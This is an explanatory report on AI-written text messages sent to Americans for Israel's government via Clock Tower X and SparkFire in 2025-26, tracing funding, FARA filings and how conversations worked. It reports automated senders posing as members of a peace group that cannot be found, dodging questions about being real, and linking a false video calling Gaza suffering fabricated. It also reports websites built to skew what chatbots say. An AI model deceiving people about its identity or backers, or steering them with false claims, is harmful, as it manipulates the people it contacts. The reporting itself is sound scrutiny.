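# The AI-Written Text Messages in Israel's 2026 Campaign to Influence US Opinion

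## What were the text messages, and how did they come to light?

From November 2025 until at least June 2026, people across the United States received text messages about Israel from strangers. The senders gave a first name (John, Emma, Sarah, Matt), said they were with a group called Friends for Peace or Partners in Peace, and asked for the recipient's opinion. People who answered got replies that defended Israel and linked to videos and websites. Journalists have not found an organisation that fits either name. The Israeli government paid for the messages. It had hired Brad Parscale, a manager of Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign, to improve its standing with Americans. Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, paid an AI texting company called SparkFire to run the conversations.

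The first published account, Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts*, opens with one recipient's exchange. Jessica, a mother in Alabama, describes her views as America First and has doubts about the US relationship with Israel. On the evening of 7 January 2026, she got a text from "John with Friends for Peace", who was collecting views on Israel and asked if she had a moment. The text ended with "Stop2End", an instruction for opting out. She wondered whether she would regret answering; John offered a "listening ear", and they texted for three days. When she said she got much of her news from X, John warned her about fake accounts posing as civilians in Gaza and sent a YouTube video claiming that the images of bombing and starvation there were fabricated. The video was on Allies for Peace, a channel Clock Tower X had set up about ten weeks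 earlier.

By July the opening question had changed with the news. *Israel's $50 Million Experiment to Change U.S. Public Opinion*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Severns, Dawsey and Andrews, 2026), describes texts from "Emma" or "Sarah" asking how the peace talks with Iran would affect global security.

### The budget behind the messages

Support for Israel in the US was falling when the texts began, and it continued to fall. By March 2026 about 60 percent of American adults viewed the country unfavourably. The Israeli government responded by spending far more on public diplomacy, known in Hebrew as *hasbara* (literally "explanation"). For 2025 the Foreign Ministry got an extra 545 million shekels ($149 million), according to The Times of Israel's *Massive public diplomacy budget boost approved for Foreign Ministry*. The Jerusalem Post puts that at more than 20 times the usual allotment.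 Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar said Israel had to work on the public as well as on elected officials, because public opinion influences officials in a democracy.

The 2026 budget is much larger. The Jerusalem Post's *Smotrich, Sa'ar approve NIS 2.35 billion in hasbara budget* reports that the government had already authorised NIS 1 billion of it. Press reports in dollars have put the budget at "more than $700 million", $730 million and $750 million, which look like conversions of the same sum.

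Project 545 was named after its funding of 545 million shekels. *The Eighth Front*, a paper from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, traces the project to late 2024, when the government allocated the money and chose Eran Shayovich, chief of staff at the Foreign Ministry, to lead it. Shayovich's team spent six weeks drawing up a plan and consulted 800 people, including security analysts, a fashion model and a comedian. It then spent seven more weeks testing the plan's parts. Also in late 2024, Parscale flew to Israel to pitch his services, according to the Israeli news site Ynetnews's account of the Journal's investigation. Clock Tower X got its contract in September 2025, with Shayovich as Parscale's point of contact.

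Texting was a small part of this spending. The Times of Israel's *Israel just quintupled its PR budget to $730 million* reports that about $50 million of the 2025 money went to social media advertising and roughly $40 million to hosting 400 foreign delegations.

Severns and colleagues report that Israel's allies defend the spending as necessary to counter influence campaigns by Iran and the pro-Palestinian movement. Sa'ar said in December 2025 that Israel should treat public diplomacy like buying jets and missile interceptors, because its investment was "far from enough" compared with its opponents'. Parscale argued similarly in March 2026 in the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war*, where he denied running a "foreign influence campaign" and said the work answered false claims by Iran.

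Ilan Manor, who studies the Foreign Ministry's online presence at Ben-Gurion University, disputes that Israel starts at a disadvantage. He told The Times of Israel that its accounts reached roughly a billion people before October 2023, a scale that only the United States rivalled. Manor thinks the problem is that people no longer believe the state. The allies' argument is also a reason to run a campaign, but not to send the messages in the name of a peace group that recipients could not look up.

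### What the law makes public

Much of what is known about the messages comes from filings that US law required Parscale to make. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) allows people to do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government, but requires them to register with the Justice Department and disclose the work. A registrant names its foreign principal, which is the government or body it works for, and files the contract. Every six months it files a supplemental statement of money received and spent. It must also submit copies of the content it distributes, known as informational materials, and label them with a "conspicuous statement" saying who is distributing them and for whom. The Justice Department posts the filings online.

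Clock Tower X (2026) filed an email dated 22 April 2026 from a sender called The Truth about Iran. The email carries a notice in capitals that Clock Tower X is distributing the material "on behalf of the State of Israel".

Most pro-Israel advocacy in the US is not covered by the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the best-known lobby group, does not register, saying that it is funded by Americans and takes no direction from any foreign government. Israel long preferred to avoid registered agents. A 2018 legal memo, later leaked to *The Guardian*, warned that FARA would hurt the reputation of American groups that took Israeli money and direction. The Quincy Institute finds that Israel is no longer reluctant, having hired more firms under FARA between September 2025 and June 2026 than in the previous two years combined. Hiring firms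 directly gave the government control over the message, but it also created a public record through the firms' FARA filings.

Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reported Clock Tower X's registration on 30 September 2025, more than a month before the first texts, so the public could already read that Israel had engaged Parscale for a nationwide campaign. The texting was harder to see. Responsible Statecraft later searched the contract for a provision that might cover it, and the closest match was a clause on monthly "audience segmentation and sentiment analysis". A supplemental statement lists the firms that were paid, but it is filed months later and does not identify the people who received messages.

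### From first texts to front page

The texts started in November 2025, two weeks after Allies for Peace posted its first video. Some of the early senders called themselves Partners in Peace. The National Collegiate Honors Council, which oversees a partnership of the same name with the Nobel Peace Center, began to get phone calls about the messages. In mid-December the senders switched to the name Friends for Peace. It is unknown whether the calls had anything to do with the change.

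Nick Cleveland-Stout first reported the texts in *Responsible Statecraft* on 9 February 2026. He had collected dozens of examples, some in Spanish, sent from four phone numbers to people in California, Florida, Texas, Wisconsin and elsewhere. His evidence against Clock Tower X was largely circumstantial. The texts kept linking to its websites and videos, and the dates fitted. The strongest evidence was the senders' acknowledgement in one conversation that they had the support of "Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel". Cleveland-Stout wrote that the campaign "appears to be led" by Parscale, who did not respond to questions. He could not say how many people had received the texts, how the senders had got their numbers, or whether "John" was a person or a program.

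*Responsible Statecraft* is the magazine of the Quincy Institute, which is critical of US policy on Israel. This matters because much of the record comes from people at the institute. Cleveland-Stout, a researcher there, wrote the February report and co-wrote the next important one in May, and the Journal quoted him as an expert in July. The connection doesn't make the reporting wrong, and anyone can check the payments and website labels against the public filings. But until the Journal found a recipient of its own, readers mostly had to trust *Responsible Statecraft*'s account of the text conversations.

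The next mention came on 25 April, in Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*. The article described Parscale's attempt to shape what AI chatbots say about Israel, and near the end listed "a text messaging campaign" among his team's other activities. Axios stated this without the hedging in February's report, but gave no details.

On 28 May, Cleveland-Stout and Sweet (2026) named the company running the conversations in *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Israeli Money to Allies' Firms*, a report for The Intercept on a new FARA filing. The same article ran in Responsible Statecraft as *Trump pal funneled millions of Israeli gov't cash into US media*. The filing showed that Clock Tower X had paid about $6 million to SparkFire Technologies, which the reporters identified as the AI chatbot company leading the texting. Until then, the evidence linking the texts to Israeli money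 had been only matching web links and one sender's admission. The reporters still did not know how many people SparkFire had contacted, and neither SparkFire nor Parscale answered them.

In mid-July the wider campaign became a political quarrel in Washington, though not because of the texts. Time magazine published an investigation of Clock Tower X's work among young conservatives. According to Ynetnews's summary, US officials had grown suspicious when several pro-Trump influencers posted nearly identical criticism after a temporary ceasefire deal with Iran on 17 June. Vice President JD Vance raised this on Joe Rogan's podcast and accused some Israeli officials of manipulating American opinion to keep the war going. The Iranian diplomat Abbas Araghchi cited the report as proof of an Israeli campaign to "bamboozle" the administration, according to the US news site Common Dreams.

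Parscale denied working against Trump. "Everything I created and did is publicly disclosed through the FARA process," he said in a statement in the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance's claim of Israeli influence campaign*. This is fairly accurate about the money, since a FARA filing exposed SparkFire. But the disclosures would have been little help to someone looking at a text from "Emma", who would have needed to know the name Clock Tower X to search for them.

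The Journal's investigation followed on 18 July and is the report that most people heard about, though much of it was already in print. *Responsible Statecraft* had reported the name Friends for Peace, Parscale's role and the Israeli contract in February, and SparkFire's part in May. The Journal added figures for the campaign's scale, reporting "millions" of texts and a contract now worth more than $45 million. The $50 million in its headline covers several firms' work for Israel and is not the cost of the texts. The Journal also got answers from people who had ignored earlier questions. SparkFire said in a statement that human staff take part in the conversations. According to Ynetnews, when Parscale was asked whether Friends for Peace was a real organisation, he asked the reporters what they would define as one. One recipient agreed to be named. Beth Surdut, a Jewish artist, got her text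 in June and told "John" that she did not think he was real.

Some details changed as other outlets retold the story. Severns and colleagues wrote of millions of texts. WBUR's *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026), the introduction to a radio interview with Severns on 6 August, describes texts flooding the phones of millions of Americans. That is a larger claim, since one person can receive many texts in a single conversation. The Jerusalem Post wrote of "thousands" of recipients. Some headlines and summaries also call the recipients "voters". Ynetnews uses "US voters" in the line describing its article, but the article itself refers to US citizens, and the original reports use "Americans". "Voters" suggests a method of selection that Cleveland-Stout's reporting does not support, because he could not establish why the senders chose these people.

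A blogger, faustotounsi, had reposted the Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front* by 30 July, although the paper is sometimes dated to August. On the texts, it mostly repeats what *Responsible Statecraft* had published, so it should not count as independent confirmation. It adds context by presenting the texts, the payments to influencers and the websites built for chatbots as part of the more than $1 billion that it estimates Israel has spent on public diplomacy since October 2023. It also puts Clock Tower X's contract at $46.5 million over one year, the largest active Israeli contract under FARA.

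There has been little new reporting on the text messages since August. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) covered the contract again on 2 October, but it is about chatbots. It is also a weak source, because it is unsigned and the AI model Claude helped to research and draft it. No news report appears to have established whether Friends for Peace was still texting Americans after the summer.

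## Which companies wrote and sent the messages?

Israel's Foreign Ministry reached the people who got the texts through three companies. Havas Media Germany passed on the money, Clock Tower X held the contract for the American work, and SparkFire ran the conversations. Public documents cover Havas and Clock Tower X fairly well but contain much less about SparkFire, even though it was the company most directly involved in the messages.

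### The ministry and Havas

Parscale's contact at the Foreign Ministry, Eran Shayovich, celebrated Project 545 in a January 2026 LinkedIn post that Cleveland-Stout quoted: "In the past year, we began to fight back seriously." Parscale returned to Israel regularly to brief officials, according to Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026). He described one goal of the work as learning what concerned people most about Israel, countering those concerns, and reporting the responses to the government. But nobody has shown that Shayovich or his staff read the texts before they went out.

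It is unclear whether Israel's Government Advertising Agency, which handles publicity for the ministries, was involved in the campaign. The agency may have hired Havas, but Clock Tower X's latest contract filing lists Havas's client only as "the State of Israel." The Quincy Institute found that the Foreign Ministry gave the agency more than $300,000 in April 2024 to promote content about Iran, but that was well over a year before Parscale's contract.

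Havas is a French advertising group within the Bolloré conglomerate. Israel has paid it more than $100 million since 2018, at first mainly to promote tourism, according to a *Haaretz* tally cited by the Quincy Institute. Israel now regularly hires American publicity firms through Havas, which has brought in seven under FARA since 2024. A Havas employee told the institute that Israel needed a middleman with creative agencies and media contacts. Havas's German branch, in Frankfurt, handles Clock Tower X's contract. Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* reports that the branch acted through a consultant, Nathalie Nikpour-Wagner, when Israel enlarged that contract in December 2025.

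Havas had earlier subcontracted work for Israel to SKDK, a public relations firm close to the Democratic Party, under a plan that included using bots to amplify pro-Israel posts. The news site Sludge exposed the plan on 15 September 2025. SKDK denied having done any bot work and ended the contract, and Parscale registered three days after the exposé. *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) presents Clock Tower X as one of three new firms that stepped in after SKDK left. SKDK's departure can't fully explain Parscale's involvement, since he had pitched his services to Israel in late 2024.

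### Clock Tower X and Brad Parscale

Parscale signed Clock Tower X's registration and disclosed his partnership with Havas on another form, according to Mediaite's *Former Trump Campaign Manager Registers as Foreign Agent for Israel*. Havas therefore seems to have been involved from the start, although Cleveland-Stout and Sweet write that Israel at first hired Clock Tower X directly.

Shaw lists the work in the original contract as at least 100 videos, graphics and other pieces a month, 5,000 variants of them, and 50 million paid views of advertising, with 80 percent of the content made for the platforms that Generation Z uses. The list doesn't include text conversations. Neither does the next contract, which Clock Tower X (2026) filed on 7 June 2026, after the texts had been going out for seven months. In that filing, which he signed under penalty of perjury, Parscale described the work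 as "strategic communications, planning, and media services" for a campaign against antisemitism. The attached schedule lists only "Digital Advertising" for each month from April to October.

Havas's role as intermediary also makes the paperwork harder to follow. On the June form, Clock Tower X named "HAVAS Media Network" as its foreign principal and mentioned Israel only in the description of the work. The U.S. Department of Justice identifies the principal more clearly in its own list of the firm's filings, as the "State of Israel via Havas Media Germany GmbH".

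Parscale became known for running the digital side of Trump's 2016 campaign. Truthout notes that he hired Cambridge Analytica for it. That firm used Facebook data to tailor political messages to small groups of people, a practice called microtargeting. Ynet reports that Parscale is no longer in regular contact with the president but still has ties to the Trump family. In his pitch to Israeli officials, he said the companies he had built and invested in were "probably the biggest thing outside Fox News" for fighting misinformation and hatred of Jews.

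Parscale's job at Salem Media has drawn more criticism than the texts have. He is chief strategy officer of Salem, a conservative Christian company that owns a radio network and websites such as RedState, and hosts commentators including Hugh Hewitt, Scott Jennings and Lara Trump. His contract with Israel required Clock Tower X to work its messages into Salem's programmes and sites, so he was working for both Israel and the company that was to carry the messages. Ashley Evdokimo, Salem's vice president for communications, was in a similar position. She also works at Parscale's digital strategy company, Campaign Nucleus, and registered as a foreign agent for Israel in October 2025.

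David Santrella is Salem's chief executive, so Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, overstated Parscale's position when he asked how a registered foreign agent could be running the second-largest conservative talk network. Salem and Parscale say that they do not pay hosts to say anything specific about Israel and that the money bought online advertising. There is still a conflict of interest, but none of the reporting connects Salem to the text messages.

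### The staff and the smaller contractors

Responsible Statecraft counted 18 people on Clock Tower X's Israel contract in May 2026, and 14 of them worked for Convergence Media, a campaign and publicity firm led by the Republican strategist Mike Shields. Shields had been chief of staff at the Republican National Committee and an adviser to Kevin McCarthy, a former Speaker of the House. He and Parscale had promoted each other for years. During Trump's first term, Parscale often persuaded Republican campaigns, including that of Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, to hire Convergence. Shields also runs Portman Road Strategies, which Clock Tower X paid for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising.

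The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* mentions "scores of staff" from Convergence, which suggests more than the 18 counted here. The team grew in July 2026, when five more people filed individual registrations for Clock Tower X.

The filings contain a small sign of Convergence's daily involvement. Clock Tower X gave the Justice Department a copy of the April email from The Truth about Iran, which had been printed from an inbox headed "Convergence Media Mail" at 9:36 on the morning after the email's date. Someone with a Convergence account was evidently collecting the wider campaign's emails for disclosure. That person may have had nothing to do with the texts, and no similar printout of a text conversation has been found.

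Clock Tower X also paid two technology companies whose tasks are unclear. One, Three Tech, is a software developer founded in 2024 whose chief executive advertises a team of "80 Serbian engineers" on LinkedIn. A marketing firm at Clock Tower X's address in Medina, Ohio, lists Three Tech as a certified partner. The other, Eyesover, is an AI company of Parscale's at the same address. Either company could have supplied software or data for the texting, but could just as easily have worked on the websites. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet do not connect either one to the messages.

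Parscale's firm invests in Market Brew, which helped design the websites for AI chatbots, and he invests in Influentable, which pays social media influencers for posts. He told the Journal that he had not hired influencers for Israel.

### SparkFire

On 18 May 2026, Clock Tower X filed the supplemental statement that revealed SparkFire's role. Its contract terms with SparkFire are not public because FARA's filing requirement applies to contracts with foreign principals, not to those with suppliers such as SparkFire.

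On 5 August 2026 the political committee Jefferson Rising reported paying $110,335 to SparkFire Technologies, LLC, for "SMS messaging" in the US Senate race in Texas. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), which covers money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign, names the Democrat James Talarico as the candidate concerned and gives SparkFire's address as Suite 400, 999 Peachtree Street, Atlanta. The company's name and line of business match those of Clock Tower X's supplier, so this is almost certainly the same firm. The payment came about two weeks after the Journal's investigation, so the publicity had not ended SparkFire's political work.

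Both of the SparkFire customers known from these filings may be connected to Parscale. In a post on X that he later deleted, Parscale wrote that his political action committee had given a million dollars to a campaign at JD Vance's request. The Quincy Institute says this appears to be connected to a $1 million gift from the Jefferson Rising Fund to a group backing Nate Morris, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky. If the institute is right, and the fund and the committee in Texas are the same body, then both customers are connected to him. The election report shows no sign that Israeli money paid for the Texas messages, and federal law bars foreign nationals from contributing to American elections.

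Neither the election report nor the news coverage names SparkFire's founders or owners. Few of its customers are known either, which is less surprising. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a report for the US public broadcaster NPR, found that companies selling AI texting to candidates have clients who would rather not go public. Marty Santalucia, a partner in one such company, said this is because candidates want to protect their methods and because nobody knows yet how the public will react to them.

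### Tying the texts to Clock Tower X

When Cleveland-Stout first wrote about the texts in February, SparkFire's name had not appeared in any filing, so he had to work from the messages. The four phone numbers he identified were little help because they all used voice over IP, which sends messages over the internet instead of through a phone carrier.

The links in the messages were more useful. When a man called Nate refused to answer "Tom" from Partners in Peace until Tom said where he got his information, Tom sent him a link to Allyvia, a website about the benefits of the US alliance with Israel. Several other recipients got links to the same site. "Sara from Friends for Peace" sent someone a video called "Tunnels", in which the commentator Douglas Murray tells Joe Rogan about weapons and tunnel entrances in Gaza's hospitals. Clock Tower X made that video too. Many commenters on the video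 wrote that they had got the link by text, and the top comment called the message a scam.

The sites' owner was easy to identify. Poulson checked nine of the names Clock Tower X publishes under, including Allyvia and Allies for Peace, and found that they disclosed the firm's work for Israel. An Allyvia page that Clock Tower X (2026) submitted to the Justice Department in February carries the same notice.

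Anyone who supports Israel can send a stranger a pro-Israel video, so links alone do not prove much. These links are persuasive because the material was so obscure. When Poulson looked, the most popular video on Allies for Peace had about 8,900 views, and the one on Allyvia's home page had 364. It's hard to see why unconnected volunteers in several states would all have chosen such little-known pages. The timing also fits, since the YouTube channel posted its first video two weeks before the texts began.

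The sender named Clock Tower X and Israel in only one conversation, and the wording was almost exactly that of the notice on the websites. Someone may have prepared the answer for recipients who asked about funding. A chatbot could also have copied the wording from the websites it was promoting, in which case the answer adds less to the evidence from the links than it seems to. Either way, whoever set up the conversation had supplied it with Clock Tower X's material.

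Later reports by Axios and The Intercept removed most of the doubt. SparkFire also answered the Journal's questions about the conversations, which it was unlikely to do if the texts were someone else's.

### Who chose the words

No published account names the language model that wrote the texts. SparkFire could have built its service on a model from a large AI company or on one that it runs itself. If it used a large AI company's model, that company would have its own rules on political persuasion and might have records of the conversations.

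No one has identified who wrote the prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play and what to argue. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, told Javaid that a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and that the AI takes over when the recipient replies. If SparkFire works the same way, a person wrote John's greeting. A person may also have written some of the later replies. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, read some of the conversations for Cleveland-Stout and thought that certain replies came from a prepared list of questions and comments. SparkFire's staff or the Convergence employees on Clock Tower X's team could have written such a list.

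It is also unclear whether Israel approved the messages. The contract measured Clock Tower X's performance by "sentiment movement" among the people it reached, according to the Washington Examiner. Some in Israel were unhappy with the results by July. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026), a summary of Time's investigation, reports frustration with Parscale in Jerusalem: "He was supposed to make things better. Things have only gotten worse." This complaint is about results and doesn't show whether anyone at the ministry had ever read a conversation.

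## How did a conversation work?

Jessica's exchange with "John" was typical, since most of its steps also appear in other people's conversations. John began by greeting her, asking for her views and giving the opt-out instruction "Stop2End". People don't normally include an opt-out when texting one person, so this was a sign from the start that John was writing to many.

Companies that sell AI texting to political campaigns start conversations in much the same way. Tom Carroll, who runs one called Convos, told Javaid that its bots write a sentence, introduce themselves and then ask a question. The senders kept this pattern when they changed the subject to Iran in the summer.

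When Jessica hesitated, John offered her a "listening ear". A software engineer in California got similar reassurance from "Emma". In *My First Encounter With a Political Spambot*, Bedor noticed that Emma kept repeating "I'm here to listen". Such offers give the other person a reason to keep typing, but John's was misleading, since he had an argument to make and a video to send.

Jessica then told John that she got much of her news from X. He had probably asked, since Cleveland-Stout found the question in other exchanges. "Matt" from Partners in Peace asked a Christian woman called Chantel where she got her information about Gaza. She named PBS and the Guardian, among others, and told him how her father's experience as a veteran had shaped her views. Nate instead demanded to know Tom's sources first, and got the link to Allyvia in response.

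John used Jessica's answer to cast doubt on her source. After warning her about fake Gaza accounts, he advised her to check her sources before believing anything, added "Learn more here", and sent the Allies for Peace video. His message, as Cleveland-Stout quotes it, didn't mention that an Israeli government contractor had made the video. Several other people got the same video, according to the Quincy Institute.

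Over the three days, John also argued that the relationship between the two countries was about "mutual benefit and shared interests". That argument might appeal to Jessica, who describes her views as America First. But it is also the main theme of Allyvia, which the senders recommended to people with various views, so John may have given her the standard argument rather than one chosen for her.

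### SparkFire's "flywheel"

SparkFire's main service is called the flywheel, a marketing term for a process in which each round helps the next. Responsible Statecraft reports that AI sends someone a personalised message and then analyses the conversation that follows, and that SparkFire stores the data and uses it to target further messages to that person.

Jessica's remark about X would have let the system identify which source to discredit. Chantel's answers were more useful because they included a family history that no marketing list was likely to contain.

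This description mixes two abilities. The first is referring back to something a person wrote earlier in a conversation. Any chatbot can do this, because the software gives the model the previous messages each time it writes a new one. In screenshots that recipients shared with reporters, the texts seem compassionate and refer to what the person has said. The second ability is keeping that information and using it weeks later in a new conversation, which would make SparkFire's service a flywheel. No published exchange shows this happening. It may well have happened, but the evidence for it is the description of the product.

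SparkFire says that its AI conversations are more productive than traditional text campaigns, and it advertises a 45 percent conversion rate. Even if the texts persuaded no one, they could give Israel useful information. Javaid found that AI texting companies also sell their bots as a way to learn what people want, and campaigns then use that information in later messages. Parscale said his work included telling the Israeli government how people responded. It isn't clear whether Israel received whole conversations or only summaries.

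Long exchanges like Jessica's are probably rare. At Vector Political, another AI texting company, about 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. If SparkFire's rates were similar, 5 to 20 of every 1,000 people it contacted would have exchanged that many.

### Was a person or a machine writing?

The texts could have been fully automated, with a language model writing each reply and software sending it without human review. Staff could have reviewed and sent the model's drafts. Or someone could have written a set of replies in advance for a person or a program to choose from. A single conversation could also have combined these methods.

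The most common clue to how the texts were written is that they restated what the person had said. Beth Surdut, the artist who told the Journal about her exchange, found it circular because everything she said came back in different words, according to Ynetnews. Megan Iorio, the privacy lawyer who read some of the conversations for Cleveland-Stout, noticed that some replies summarised the person's message and then added a question or comment that seemed to come from a prepared list. She thought this could mean a "somewhat rudimentary chatbot", or people using a tool to select or generate their replies. She was sure only that the texts were automated or scripted in some way and were "not genuine conversations with a person".

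The replies can't have come entirely from a prepared list. Each one summarized opinions Surdut had given, so a person or a program must have written at least that part during the conversation. People can restate what someone has said, as counsellors do to show they are listening, but a language model can do it much faster.

Bedor tried to find out whether a language model was writing the replies by sending nonsense. He told Emma about polyamory, invited her to join his "polycule" (a group of people linked by romantic relationships) and declared his love. Emma was not receptive. He then posed as a confused grandparent, and Emma became more engaged. Bedor said he couldn't prove that a language model had written the replies. But he said he had "high confidence" that one had, because of the repeated phrases, the apparent guardrails (limits developers put on what a model will discuss) and the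 credulous answers.

Emma's refusal to join a polycule is weak evidence that AI wrote the replies, because most people doing this job would also have refused. Emma's acceptance of the grandparent is stronger evidence. Anyone following the thread would have noticed that a stranger who had been making romantic advances was suddenly writing as someone's confused grandparent. If a staff member approved those replies, they were not paying much attention.

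The timing of Emma's replies suggests that a person was also involved. Some came quickly and others took several hours, whereas Carroll says Convos' bots respond within 30 seconds. But SparkFire could have programmed the delays to make Emma seem human, or its system could have held messages in a queue. Bedor guessed that AI wrote the texts and a person pressed send.

Bedor also saw a legal reason for having people send the texts. He reads the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the federal law on unwanted calls and texts, as requiring prior consent for automated texts to strangers but not for texts that a person sends. He calls this reading "amateur lawyering", done with the help of AI. If he is right, SparkFire had a reason to employ people to press send even if they added nothing to the conversation.

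A small team could have done this even for millions of texts, since one person pressing send every two seconds would get through a million in about 14 working weeks. Reading each draft properly would have taken much longer, which may be why Emma's replies seem inattentive.

SparkFire told the Journal that its staff take part from start to finish and "interact directly" with the people they text. CTech's *Israel's new influence campaign brings AI into the battle for American opinion* reports this statement but introduces the campaign as "automated messaging". The two descriptions could both be accurate, depending on what the staff did. "Interact directly" suggests that they wrote the messages themselves, but it could also describe employees who only sent the AI's drafts. SparkFire also had an interest in stressing human involvement, for the legal reason that Bedor gives.

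Human approval of AI drafts, with some prepared lines mixed in, fits the evidence best. It accounts for the restating, the stock phrases, the uneven delays and SparkFire's statement. Full automation is possible, but only if the delays had a technical cause and the statement was false or very misleading. Iorio read texts from the campaign's first months, while Surdut's came in June, and SparkFire could have changed the system in between. The company's sending records would probably settle the question, but they are not public.

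Recipients who asked whether they were texting a real person didn't get a clear answer. When Surdut told John that she didn't think he was real, he tried to persuade her that he was. Emma never denied being a language model, but she hadn't replied to Bedor's direct questions about it by the time he published his account. If an employee was pressing send, a real person was at the other end only in a limited sense, because that person was not the "John" who wanted to hear what Surdut thought.

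### John, Emma and Friends for Peace

In the published exchanges, the senders gave only ordinary first names. Besides John and Emma, there were Sarah (or Sara), Matt and Tom. A sender named John wrote to Jessica in January and to Surdut in June. The campaign probably reused a few names, though John could have been a single employee.

The name of the group also varied. In one conversation, the sender admitted that they "use different names" for the organisation. Emma told Bedor that she was with Friends for Peace, but the website she gave him belonged to Allyvia. Bedor and Surdut both searched for Friends for Peace and found no website. Ynetnews reports that the group does not appear to exist as a nonprofit or a limited liability company. When the Journal asked Parscale about the group, he asked for a definition, though he could have named an office or a member if it had one.

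The name "Friends for Peace" does appear in one of Clock Tower X's filings. On 26 March 2026 the firm sent the Justice Department a copy of an article from one of its websites, Fact Signal's *A Palestinian Pattern of Backing the Wrong Side* (2026). The name is at the bottom of the page, near links to eight of the firm's other sites, including Allyvia, and a notice that Clock Tower X distributes the material for Israel. The layout suggests that "Friends for Peace" was the heading for the list of sites. If so, it was a brand for a group of websites, which may be what Parscale had in mind when he questioned the definition.

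The name at the foot of the page connects the texts to Clock Tower X more firmly than the links that John and Tom sent, because only the people who run a website can put a name there, while anyone can link to it. The same part of the page has a link marked "Mobile T&C", presumably terms and conditions for text messages, which businesses commonly publish when they text the public. The same filing includes a page from Paxpoint, another of the sites, with a similar link and a dummy telephone number, 123-456-7890. The filing came more than six weeks after Cleveland-Stout's first report, and it isn't clear whether the name was already on the websites when Jessica got her text.

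### What the links led to

Allyvia is the website recipients mention most. According to its pages, missile defence, joint military training and Israeli security technology save lives in both countries. It also promotes the alliance as a source of jobs and shared values. Someone who opened the link would have found a one-sided case of the kind lobby groups routinely make.

The video that John sent Jessica was much more extreme. "Bombs, starvation, collapsed buildings: all fabricated content," it said, and it told viewers to "demand truth". The claim that all of it was fabricated is false, although some of what Jessica saw on X may have been fake. The Quincy Institute puts the Palestinian death toll at more than 70,000, and Joyce Msuya, a senior United Nations humanitarian official, said in 2025 that over half a million people in Gaza faced starvation, destitution and death. Clock Tower X made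 a website on the same theme, called Feeding You Fiction, with videos claiming that footage from Gaza was staged.

Other videos addressed particular arguments. "Tunnels", the edited Joe Rogan clip that Sara sent, defended Israel's conduct around hospitals. A video from April 2026 said the decision to attack Iran "wasn't about Israel" but about Americans' own safety. It answered a suspicion many Americans had by then, that Israel had pushed the United States into the war.

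The websites covered the war in more detail. Within days of the first strikes in late February, they were publishing articles in which Iranians were "already seeing in these strikes the possibility of liberation", according to Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026). One article presented the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as an advance for human rights. Others linked anti-war protesters to funding networks connected with the Chinese Communist Party. Even Paxpoint, which says it shows Israel's commitment to peace and coexistence, ran an article in March arguing that Iran preferred confrontation to diplomacy.

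Fact Signal's article is more careful than the video about Gaza, and probably more persuasive as a result. It begins with the Palestine Liberation Organization's well-documented support for Saddam Hussein after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the mass departure of Palestinians from Kuwait that followed. It then moves to Hamas's renewed ties with the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad in 2022 and to Palestinian support for Iran in 2026. The article gives footnotes for its facts, but its argument is weak because it treats decisions by rival organisations over more than 30 years as one Palestinian habit. It even mentions that Hamas called on Iran to stop attacking its Gulf neighbours, but dismisses this because Hamas also defended Iran's right to fight Israel and the United States.

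The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* reports that the websites were also meant to influence what chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude tell people about Israel, which the contract calls "GPT framing results".

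## Who received the messages, and how were they chosen?

The only published figure for the size of the text campaign is the Journal's "millions" of messages, which CTech and WBUR changed to millions of people. SparkFire says it can reach millions of people, but The Intercept described the actual scale of its texting as unknown.

The number of recipients must be lower than the number of texts, because a single conversation takes many texts. Figures from another company, Vector Political, allow a rough estimate. Its partner Marty Santalucia told Javaid that Vector had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 by July and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. If everyone who replies counts as one conversation, Vector's reply rate of 5 to 10 percent means that it contacted 200,000 to 600,000 people and sent them an average of 4 to 12 texts each. At the same ratio, three million texts from SparkFire would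 have gone to 240,000 to 720,000 people.

This is a rough estimate. Vector may count only longer exchanges as conversations, in which case it contacted more people and sent each fewer texts. SparkFire may have sent a larger share of greetings that nobody answered. The Journal's total could also include the texts that recipients wrote back. Still, a few hundred thousand recipients would fit the reporting as well as several million would.

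Journalists have seen far fewer cases than that. The dozens of exchanges that Cleveland-Stout collected, including one with Lachlan, a student in Indiana, came from only four phone numbers. The campaign could still have been large, since internet-based numbers can send texts in bulk and his sources may have come across only some of the numbers in use. It is also hard to infer much from the recipients' states, since three of them, California, Texas and Florida, are the country's most populous and almost any national mailing would reach them.

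### Audiences in the contract

Clock Tower X's contract has a clause on monthly "audience segmentation and sentiment analysis", which Cleveland-Stout says covers Generation Z (people born from about 1997 to 2012) and other important groups of Americans. Audience segmentation means dividing people into groups, for example by age, religion or politics, so that each group can get different content. Sentiment analysis means estimating how favourably people feel about something from what they write.

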